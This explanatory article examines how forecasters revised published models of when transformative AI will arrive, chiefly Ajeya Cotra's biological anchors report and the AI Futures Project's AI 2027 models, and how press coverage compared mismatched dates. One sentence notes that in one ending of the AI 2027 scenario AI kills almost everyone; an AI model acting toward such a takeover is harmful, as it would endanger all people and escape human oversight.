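# How authors revise their published models of when transformative AI will arrive, and how to read the revisions

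## What a timeline model is and why its dates change

A timeline model is an explicit calculation that turns assumptions about AI progress into a probability distribution over the dates at which AI might reach some milestone. The approach has roots in the 1980s and 1990s, when writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil compared the falling price of computation with estimates of the human brain's computing power. Two later models have the fullest public record of changes. Ajeya Cotra wrote the first, known as the biological anchors report, at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She released it as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that it might well contain errors. The second appeared in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027* (2025), in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describe a scenario where AI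 overtakes human researchers during 2027.

Both sets of authors have since revised their work. A revision here means any public change that authors make to their own forecast or model. In 2022, Cotra moved her dates earlier. During 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier.

People base decisions on these dates. Cotra told the interviewer Daniel Filan that Open Philanthropy cared most about whether the chance of AI transforming the world within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent. If it was, the organisation would put more money into AI risk and could be more specific about which institutions and techniques to work on. If she had found no plausible way for transformative AI to arrive within 30 years, work that takes longer to have an effect, such as programmes for high-school students, would have looked better.

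### From assumptions to a distribution of dates

A timeline model has inputs, such as the yearly fall in the price of computation, and a rule that uses them to calculate when a milestone will arrive. Because nobody knows the inputs exactly, the author gives each one a range, with more weight on some values than on others. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates the date, and repeats this many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. The share of runs in which the milestone arrives in a given year is the model's probability for that year. Many of the ranges are not based on data. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes only some of its parameter values as empirically grounded and the rest as intuitive guesses.

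The table shows an invented distribution of this kind, together with what its imaginary author believes after further thought.

| Year of arrival | Model output | Running total | Overall forecast | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% | 11% | 18% |
| 2029 | 13% | 39% | 10% | 28% |
| 2030 | 10% | 49% | 9% | 37% |
| 2031 | 8% | 57% | 7% | 44% |
| 2032 | 6% | 63% | 7% | 51% |
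| 2033 to 2040 | 17% | 80% | 21% | 72% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 100% | 28% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. In the model output, the cumulative probability is 49% at the end of 2030, so the median falls early in 2031, about three years after the mode. Arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come decades late, and this long tail makes the median later without changing the mode. The AI 2027 forecasts have the same shape. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

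The model output is the result of the calculation. The overall forecast, which the AI Futures Project calls its "all-things-considered" view, is what the author believes after adjusting for what the calculation leaves out. The imaginary author suspects that the model omits some obstacles, and so moves some probability to later years. This shifts the median to late 2032 but leaves the mode at 2028.

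Real adjustments can be larger. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement to AI 2027 on its timeline model, contains two versions of the calculation. With Eli Lifland's inputs, their medians were 2027 and 2028, but his overall median was 2030 because he allowed for the possibility that the framework was poor or had missed something. Cotra made almost no adjustment in 2020. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the report's median of about 2050 had been close to her own view. Correcting for missing factors can also move a date earlier. In January 2026, Lifland put full automation of coding about a year and a half later than his model did. He put general expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier than the model did, because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

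AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists modes and medians, and also an "arrival date with median parameters". The authors get this date by setting every input to its median and running the model once. It can differ noticeably from the median of the full simulation.

### Biological anchors: computation measured against the brain

The milestone in Cotra's report is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra made this measurable by requiring economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her proxy for TAI's arrival was the year in which a developer could afford the computation to train a single model that would have this effect if copied widely. TAI might come sooner than that if several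 specialised models together had this effect, or later if suitable training data ran short.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the calculation into two halves. The first is the amount of computation that training would take with the methods of 2020, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Her central estimate was that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly one for each synapse. But there is no single obvious way to say how much computation "trained" the brain, so she used six readings, the anchors of the title:

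- The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes between birth and age 32, and after adjustments has a median of about 10^28 FLOP.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP.
- Three neural network anchors take a model on the scale of the brain and estimate its training from trends in machine learning. They centre on about 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP.
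- The genome anchor gives the model as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, and comes to about 10^33 FLOP.

The three neural network anchors differ in "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. (This differs from the time horizon in the AI 2027 model.) Cotra gave these three anchors a combined weight of 65%, the lifetime anchor 5%, and the evolution and genome anchors 10% each. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. The resulting estimate of the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

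The second half of the calculation is how much computation a developer can afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years and that spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by between a fifth and three tenths each year, so that training efficiency doubles every two to three years. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the improvement in how efficiently it is used. A training run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 4 × 10^25. At Cotra's rates, the effective compute that a developer can afford grows about tenfold every two and a half years until spending nears its ceiling. Each tenfold change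 in the compute requirement therefore moves the arrival date by about two and a half years, and by more once spending reaches the ceiling.

Together the two halves gave a probability of TAI of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander tried other inputs in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. He reweighted the anchors, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress, and the median moved only to about 2065. That is some evidence that the forecast is stable, though some of his changes pushed the date later and others pulled it earlier, so they partly cancelled.

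### AI 2027: the length of task that AI can complete

Lifland and Jurkovic started from measured performance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, succeeding about half the time at software tasks that would take an engineer about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

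The April 2025 forecast used the superhuman coder (SC) as its milestone. A company has an SC when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. To predict when an SC would arrive, the authors estimated how long a time horizon it would need and when the trend in time horizons would reach that length.

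The model started from a 15-minute horizon at 80% reliability in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder (SC) needs was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours to a year, Lifland's median is a little over 16 doublings away and Jurkovic's is about ten. If the doubling time stays constant, the trend reaches Lifland's median around April 2031 and Jurkovic's around December 2028.

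Lifland gave 45% weight and Jurkovic 40% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In their version each doubling was 10% shorter, so the first took 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. With that change, the same two targets arrive around April 2028 and August 2027. An endless series of such doublings adds up to only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon passes every finite length by December 2028. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland argued to Filan that the curve has to reach infinity at some point because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. He conceded that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that people disagree wildly about how capable AI must be to fully automate coding. Each of these two choices moves the date by years, and past measurements don't settle either of them.

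The full model adds time for an SC to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts a little because companies may have better models than they release. It also includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research. This effect depends on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 2 in coding means coding goes twice as fast. The second version of the model, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI reaches the top of a set of research-engineering tests and adds time for each ability those tests leave out.

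In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both versions with a new model, in which the time horizon grows with effective compute instead of directly with calendar time. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder (AC), which can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts this more plainly, saying that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. SC is similar but somewhat stronger, since it must also work very fast at low cost. A later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean TED-AI in the record of its past forecasts.

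*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) no longer bases its forecast on time horizon alone. It adds coding uplift and company revenue as other ways to locate the AC, partly because it is unclear what time horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation.

### Five causes of revision

A published date can change because its authors fixed a mistake. The AI 2027 model's code had a bug that the authors estimated had shifted the SC median by about nine months.

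A model's forecast date can change because its authors have changed the model's structure, meaning which quantities it contains and how they connect. For example, the AI Futures Project's old model counted only labour as an input to software progress, while its new model also counts the computing power available for experiments.

Authors also change their dates in response to new evidence about the world. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

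Authors may also change the milestone or the stated conditions of a forecast. The AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone from SC to AC, and Cotra lowered the threshold for TAI in 2022. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states.

The remaining cause is a change in the author's judgement of much the same facts. Lifland's AGI median, for example, went from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He has forgotten exactly why, but attributes the change at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

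Most revisions mix several of these causes. Repairs of mistakes and changes to a model's structure are the hardest to tell apart. A correction is a revision, or part of one, that the authors say repairs a mistake, but authors and critics can reasonably disagree about which changes count as corrections. The AI Futures Project's account of its December 2025 model gives examples involving how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. One was a bug, which was a mistake on any view because the code did not compute what the authors intended. The authors had also chosen a method for filling in the speedup between the present and the superhuman coder (SC) that they later found too optimistic, and replacing it looks like an ordinary change of structure.

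An assumption that nobody had noticed falls between these. The old model implied that improvements in software efficiency never get harder to find. The code ran as written, so checking it against the authors' stated method would not have exposed a fault. The authors write that they "didn't realize this implicit assumption and have now fixed it", which presents the change as a repair. Someone else could fairly call the old version a simplification, of the sort every model contains, and the new version a better description of research. Leaving out computing power for experiments could likewise be called either an error or a simplification.

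The label affects how a reader should treat the old date. If the authors fixed a bug, the old date never followed from their own assumptions, and a reader can discard it without taking any view about AI. If they changed the model's structure, the old date did follow from their earlier assumptions, and the reader has to decide whether the new ones are better.

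## Checking that two forecasts are of the same thing

Before asking why a forecast date moved, a reader should check that the old and new dates are for the same milestone, use the same statistic, come from the same person, and assume the same conditions. Otherwise, part of the gap between the dates doesn't come from anyone changing their mind. For example, the year in the title of AI 2027 is eight years earlier than Eli Lifland's January 2026 median for AGI, which was 2035. But Lifland's median was already 2031 when the scenario came out, so he had moved it by only about four years.

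### The press reports of January 2026

The AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of December 2025. In January 2026, several newspapers and magazines reported that the group's leader, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back his dates. On 27 January, the group replied that articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post contained substantial errors. Its complaints concerned how confident the forecasters had been, which statistics the articles compared, and whose forecast they reported.

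According to the reply, the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident of some milestone arriving in 2027. Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), does open with the statement that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario itself, AI kills almost everyone in only one of the two endings, and that happens in 2030. The authors' published ranges were also very wide. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC), which comes before AGI, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Jurkovic's ran from 2026 to 2040. When a forecast is spread over decades like this, even its most likely year may hold less than a fifth of the probability.

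The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns in ‘doom timeline’* is more careful on this point, and correctly describes 2027 as the most likely year. But it reports a delay of about three years without showing which dates it subtracted. It puts the automation of coding in the 2030s "rather than 2027" and gives 2034 for superintelligence, which is seven years after 2027. Three years fits the gap between 2027 and Kokotajlo's "around 2030", which the article also quotes.

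Both subtractions compare different kinds of estimate. The year 2027 was a mode and "around 2030" was a median. The authors say the model dates in the press came from running the new model once with every input at its median. The reply also makes this complaint about the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. Comparing modes gives a smaller change. In episode 50 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that the most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029 for both Kokotajlo and himself.

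The Independent also uses Kokotajlo's remark to explain the December model. But he posted it in November, before the model came out, and was comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's. The group attributed most of the model's later dates to changes in its modelling, so readers get the wrong reason as well as a mismatched date.

The reply's remaining complaint is that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror implied that a forecast based on Lifland's inputs was Kokotajlo's view. The new model's website at first opened with that forecast. A note on the page named Lifland, but Kokotajlo is better known, and the group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

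Confusing Kokotajlo's forecasts with Lifland's matters because the two men disagree by more than either had revised his own forecast since April 2025. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Comparing Kokotajlo's old median of 2028 with Lifland's new one would suggest a delay of six or seven years, but neither man revised his forecast by that much.

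This complaint doesn't fit the Independent well, because its article attributes 2034 to the group's modelling and reports Kokotajlo's "around 2030" separately. It fits Inc better, although the reply doesn't list Inc under this heading. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* gives 2034 as Kokotajlo's own forecast for superintelligence. That date would also have been wrong for Lifland, who told AXRP that his median for superintelligence was probably 2036.

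The reply is right on its main point, that the articles compared different kinds of date. But the authors had made it hard to compare mode with mode or median with median, because one number in each pair was hard to find. They admitted this: "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently".

The AI Futures Project's own announcement of the December model had the same weakness. The group wrote that full automation of coding had moved about three to five years later, from 2027–2028 in the old model to 2032 in the new one. The old dates are medians of the full simulation for SC. The new date is for the automated coder (AC), a somewhat easier milestone. It also appears to come from the single run with median inputs, because the same announcement gives Lifland's simulated median as late 2030. The announcement therefore implies a larger delay than the two simulations show.

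The group wrote to each of the publications. Only one answered, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

### Why the title names 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group started the first draft in early 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for the supplement had persuaded him that the remaining obstacles would take longer to overcome.

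The authors considered setting the scenario's events about a year later, but decided against it because rewriting would have taken a lot of time and, in Kokotajlo's view, would not really have changed the implications. He has said that they would have rewritten it if the modelling had made 2027 implausible. Lifland similarly told AXRP that changing the scenario's timing or speed was so much work that they made few such changes, and that the timelines supplement mainly served to explain their reasoning.

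They disclosed the difference in the scenario's first footnote, and Kokotajlo brought it up in interviews with the journalists Kevin Roose and Ross Douthat. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, announced it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that the story stayed in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that year most likely "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, which means there is roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

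The main page was less clear. In its second sentence, the authors call the scenario their "best guess", and the footnote is attached to that sentence. Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about modes and medians to the foreword on 22 November 2025, two months before the press dispute but more than seven months after publication. They didn't say in the note how much later the medians were.

Critics of the title "AI 2027" object that it made one year the group's public forecast, although the lead author thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after that year. Many people who know the title will never read the footnote. Lifland told AXRP that the name was one reason readers focused on the date more than the authors had expected, and that some were annoyed to find that 2027 was not the median. Kokotajlo had not expected people to make so much of it.

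In the authors' defence, a story has to be set in some year, and the most likely year is a natural choice. Lifland also thinks the attention did some good, because many readers came to believe that AGI could arrive quickly, which the authors wanted to convey.

That is a reasonable defence of the story. One year is a small difference beside forecasts that run past 2040, and a version set in 2028 would have made much the same argument. It is a weaker defence of the title, which people have used as a record of what the authors believed. Readers who measure from 2027 start Kokotajlo's revisions one year too early and Lifland's four years too early, so any later delay looks longer than it was. The authors could have prevented much of this confusion by printing their medians next to the title.

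### An easier milestone and unstated conditions

The change from SC to AC has the opposite effect. An AC doesn't have to meet the SC's requirements for speed and low cost, so a forecaster whose expectations about progress hadn't changed would give an earlier date for AC than for SC. Lifland's overall median was 2030 for SC in April 2025 and mid-2032 for AC in January 2026. If he had forecast the same milestone both times, the delay would have been longer than those dates suggest.

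Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 model gives a rough idea of how much longer. Lifland's median for the time needed to make an AI coder fast and cheap enough was 4 months in the time-horizon version and 6.9 months in the "benchmarks and gaps" version, although his 80% range in the second version ran from one month to four years. Adding the medians would bring his delay for coding to roughly two and a half years.

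Even within one person's forecast, subtracting the median for one milestone from the median for another doesn't give the median time between them. Lifland's medians for AC and AGI were about three years apart when he spoke to AXRP, but his median for the time from AC to AGI was only about 1.25 years. He explained that both steps have long tails. Suppose AC is equally likely to take 1, 4 or 20 years, and AGI is equally likely to follow half a year, 1 year or 10 years later, however long AC took. The median time to AC is 4 years, and the median time from AC to AGI is 1 year. But the nine equally likely totals have a median of 11 years, so the medians for AC and AGI are 7 years apart.

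The conditions of these forecasts were unclear until August 2026. In April 2025, the graph of SC forecasts assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown, no large catastrophe and no serious supply chain disruption. The overall forecasts were supposed to allow for geopolitics and the wider economy. In its January 2026 reply, the AI Futures Project likewise defined its overall forecasts as predictions of what will happen in the world.

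The authors acknowledged in August that their practice had been less consistent. Their supplementary materials had implied that they adjusted for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but they had not thought much about this, and some of them had explicitly assumed that no such slowdown would happen. They adopted the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible because they considered it more informative than estimating how likely each degree of slowdown was.

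This condition can change a forecast date by itself. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if nobody slows development down, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent AGI by then. The overall chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so the forecaster's median is the end of 2030 with the condition and later without it. If the forecaster had published the later date and then adopted the August condition, the published median would move earlier without any new evidence about AI. A forecaster who had always assumed no slowdown would not have to change anything. The group did not say which of its members had assumed what, so readers cannot apply the same correction to all the older forecasts.

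### April 2025 and January 2026 compared

The table keeps the author and the statistic fixed in each row. Where the record gives only a year, the change is counted from the middle of that year, as in the AI Futures Project's own graph. The forecasts in the AGI rows match most closely, but Kokotajlo's April 2025 median may not be for quite the same event as AGI in the group's sense. The group's record takes it from Alexander's launch announcement, which gives 2028 for "the intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself. However, Lifland also described 2028 to AXRP as Kokotajlo's median for AGI. The coding rows compare SC with AC, so they understate the delay by perhaps a few months. Both dates come from before the August clarification, and a difference in unstated conditions could affect any row.

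| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI, overall median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years later |
| Kokotajlo, AGI, mode | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years later |
| Lifland, AGI, overall median | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years later |
| Lifland, coding, overall median | 2030 (SC) | mid-2032 (AC) | about 2 years later |
| Lifland, coding, median of the model's simulations | 2027 and 2028 (SC, two versions) | late 2030 (AC) | about 2 to 3½ years later |

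## How Ajeya Cotra explained the 2022 revision of biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 and 2022 forecasts are easier to compare than the AI 2027 dates because both are her own overall forecasts, include a median, and give probabilities for some of the same years. The one difficulty is comparing the milestones, because by 2022 Cotra had changed her mind about what an AI would have to do to transform the world.

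In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI (TAI) from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given it 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050.

| Chance that TAI has arrived | Date in the 2020 forecast | Date in the 2022 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 years earlier |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 years earlier |
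| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 | 10 years earlier |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 | 14 years earlier |

The later dates moved furthest, which made the distribution narrower. The probability rose from 10% to 60% over 32 years in the 2020 forecast and over 24 years in the 2022 forecast.

Cotra did most of the work on the original report between May 2019 and July 2020, starting soon after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 and finishing soon after it released GPT-3. Two years later, a couple of people had asked for her current view, and she thought it was a good time to take stock. No single event led her to publish the update, which she described as "a catalog of fairly gradual changes to my thinking".

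### The reasons for earlier dates

Cotra listed seven reasons for moving her dates earlier, roughly in order of importance. The table keeps her order and matches each reason to one of the five causes of revision.

| Reason | Cause |
|---|---|
| A lower bar for TAI | Changed milestone |
| Less need for AI that learns new skills efficiently | Changed judgement |
| A separate anchor for scaled-up language models ("GPT-N") | Changed structure |
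| Feedback from investment and automation | Changed structure |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | New evidence |
| Benchmark results beat forecasts | New evidence |
| Starting value for computation per dollar was too low | Repaired mistake |

In 2020, Cotra pictured transformative AI as a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Copies of it would vastly increase the number of scientists, and the resulting technological progress would speed up further progress. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because AI that made AI development many times faster would soon produce AI that could do the rest. For example, if the field would otherwise need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times as fast would reduce that to one year.

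Cotra reasoned that automating AI development alone should be easier than automating every field, so a smaller model might be enough. She also thought that AI development suited models trained on short tasks. Lowering the threshold for transformative AI therefore reduced two inputs to her calculation, the size of the model and its effective horizon length.

For anyone comparing the two dates, this works like a change of milestone. The calculation estimates when developers can afford a model with particular abilities, and those abilities were now less demanding. One could argue that Cotra changed a judgement and not the milestone, because she still defined TAI by its effect on the world and changed only her view of which abilities would produce that effect.

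A commenter on the update objected that Cotra's tenfold example treats human labour as the main limit on AI research, when researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If experiments that AI labour cannot speed up take half of the ten years, making the other half ten times as fast cuts the total to five and a half years instead of one. The AI Futures Project's old model also failed to account for the computing power that experiments need.

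Cotra's next reason concerned meta-learning, which means training a model on many examples of learning something hard, such as a new video game, so that it gets better at learning. In 2020 she thought a transformative model would probably need this. Each training example would be long, because the model would have to learn a whole skill before anyone could score it, and this raised her median horizon length to several hours. By 2022 she no longer believed that the first transformative models would need meta-learning, though she had seen little evidence that it had come to require less compute.

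She argued that programming has an enormous number of examples to imitate, and that finished code records most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation. Models that learn inefficiently from short tasks could therefore speed up AI research first, and AI that learns new skills quickly could come later.

The GPT-N anchor, named for a future, much larger successor to GPT-3, follows from the same change of view. Cotra's original short-horizon anchor allowed for horizons from about one second to about 1,000 seconds, with a midpoint near 30, but a language model's horizon is about one second. Because training computation rises in proportion to the horizon, a language model on the scale of the brain would need about a thirtieth of the computation at the anchor's midpoint. At the growth rates in the 2020 report, that reduction brings the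 date forward by nearly four years, though only for the share of the forecast that rests on this anchor. Cotra had considered this possibility in 2020 but had not modelled it separately. She still expected developers to add further training by trial and error, using far less data than the original run.

Fourth, Cotra reconsidered her forecasts of algorithmic progress, computing prices and spending. In 2020 she had extended all three as simple trend lines, and she said she had not put much thought into them. She now wanted a model that connected the speed of research to the resources going into it. She expected progress to exceed its past rate because profitable AI products would attract more investment in chips and software, and early AI systems would take over some of the research. She did not remeasure the past rate of algorithmic progress, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio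 Anchors?* later reported that she had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute.

Cotra could have made most of these four changes in 2020, using the facts she had then. The list is roughly in order of importance, so the reasons that mattered most to her came largely from rethinking. Someone who already believed in 2020 that automating AI research would be enough had much less reason to revise their forecast in 2022. Cotra credited several of the changes to conversations with other researchers, including Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, had also discussed short-horizon training with her, so the two best-documented sets of forecasts are not fully independent.

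The next two reasons do rest on events. The 2020 model gave an 80% chance that the machine-learning methods of the time would produce TAI if developers scaled them up by a large but not astronomical amount. Deep learning could have stalled over the following two years, but it did not. Cotra counted this as only a modest update because she had expected it. Suppose that, if the methods were going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that this would become clear within those two years. Seeing no such failure would then raise the 80% to only about 84%.

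Progress on some benchmarks was also notably faster than forecasters had predicted. Cotra was unsure how much this should change her forecast, and thought it might justify a larger change than she had made. Her method started from the computing power of brains and gave little idea of what models should be able to do in the next year or two, so she had not been tracking particular abilities closely. The commenter who had raised the problem of computing power pointed out that the surprises came mostly from two tests, MATH and MMLU, and that the record results combined fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques with massive computation. The commenter took this as another sign that human labour was not the main limit on progress.

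### The mistake in the starting value

Cotra presented only the last reason as a mistake. The 2020 report assumed that one dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which she concluded was nearly ten times too low. She had used an older chip as her reference, and its replacement gave about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. She had also used public rental prices, while large companies pay about 2.5 times less. And she had assumed that developers get about a third of a chip's theoretical speed, when about half had become more realistic, which adds a further factor of 1.5. Multiplying the three factors gives about 9.4.

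Even this correction reflects some new evidence, since the newer chip was only just arriving when Cotra published and developers had since learned to use chips more fully. She raised the whole projection once but kept the same rate of improvement because, as far as she knew, that rate had roughly held.

The 2020 model gives a rough estimate of how far this moves the date. While spending is still growing, a factor of 9.4 brings the date forward by a little under two and a half years. Once spending reaches its ceiling, only cheaper chips and better algorithms add to the total, and the same factor brings the date forward by about four years. Either is a large change for the last item on the list. Cotra did not divide the ten-year change in her median among her reasons, and they overlap too much for anyone else to do it precisely. But a reader who trusted the 2020 model would have had to accept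 this part of the update even if they rejected the rest.

### The reasons for later dates

Cotra also gave reasons, which she considered much weaker, for moving her dates later. One came from research on how much data a model needs. Relying largely on Kaplan and colleagues, the 2020 report assumed that the data needed to train a model with N adjustable parameters grows in proportion to N^0.8. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in proportion to N, a finding that became known as the Chinchilla result. If the two rules agree for a model of some size, a model a thousand times larger needs about 250 times as much data under the old rule and 1,000 times as much under the new one, so training it takes about four times as much computation under the new rule.

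Some commenters found it strange that this should delay anything, since Hoffmann and colleagues had found a more efficient way to train models and developers could still use the old one. The two sides disagree because they hold different things fixed. If a forecaster fixes a level of performance, more efficient training brings the date forward. Cotra fixed the model's size at roughly that of the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data.

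That reasoning works only if the brain's balance of size and data is close to optimal. Another commenter doubted this, because a person can get more data only by living longer or taking in information faster. The brain may therefore be larger than a system with plentiful data would need to be, and a smaller model might match it. This objection is strong, and if it is correct, the Chinchilla result gave Cotra no reason to move her dates later.

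The other reason was that companies had not built more products of real value on language models, which somewhat surprised Cotra. Either the models were less impressive or turning their abilities into economic impact was harder than she had thought. When a commenter asked what she had expected, she mentioned personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding assistants that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Another commenter suspected that large technology companies were holding products back for fear of scandal. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, so this evidence was soon out of date.

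### A factor of three in the odds

Cotra also expressed the size of her revision as a change in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For TAI by 2036, the calculation is:

- In 2020: 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176
- In 2022: 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.538
- Ratio: 0.538 ÷ 0.176 = 3.05

Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Cotra therefore took the 3.05 to mean that her observations and further thinking since 2020 were about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Her probability of TAI by 2050 rose from 50% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5, from 1 to 1.5.

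The benchmark results fit this reading well, because fast progress is more likely if TAI is close. The lower bar does not fit well, because a forecaster who decides that a less capable AI would be enough is now estimating the probability of a different event, and Bayes' rule does not cover that change. Cotra acknowledged part of the difficulty by including "logical updates" from thinking more. Treating 3.05 as the strength of the evidence that arrived between 2020 and 2022 overstates that evidence, probably by a lot.

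The factor also depends on rounding. The 2020 model's own probability for 2036 was a little over 17%, and going from that figure to the same 35% gives a factor of about 2.6.

### Objections to the shape of the distribution

Several commenters worked out what Cotra's new numbers implied for each year and found the result odd.

| Period | Probability added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10 points | about 2.5 points |
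| 2026 to 2030 | 5 points | 1.25 points |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 points | 3.3 points |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 points | 3.75 points |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 points | 1 point |

Some commenters objected to the dip in the late 2020s. It is hard to see why TAI should be half as likely in a typical year from 2026 to 2030 as in the years just before. One commenter suggested lowering the probability of TAI by 2026 to 5%, and another suggested moving the 10% point to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and was tempted to move it to one of those years, though she added that such intuitions changed from day to day. A third commenter defended the early bump because rapid growth in computation might end before 2026. Cotra had not made that argument, and the dip looks more like an accident of rough numbers than something she believed.

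She did defend the sharp drop in the yearly probability of TAI after 2040. She replied that spending on large training runs was rising quickly from a low base, and that the chance of TAI in any given year rose with it. If the boom did not produce TAI, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars by the 2040s or 2050s and would find it hard to keep increasing that. Progress would then slow, and the yearly probability would fall.

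The commenter accepted that spending would slow but not that anyone could know it would happen around 2040. If the slowdown might come in 2035, 2040 or 2050, averaging over those cases makes the curve flatten more gradually. Cotra's numbers also imply that, if TAI has not arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years (10 points out of the remaining 50), and the commenter expected that chance to be much higher. The commenter's argument is stronger, because Cotra gave a reason for the curve to flatten but not for it to flatten so abruptly. A more gradual flattening would raise her 60% for 2050 but would not change her median.

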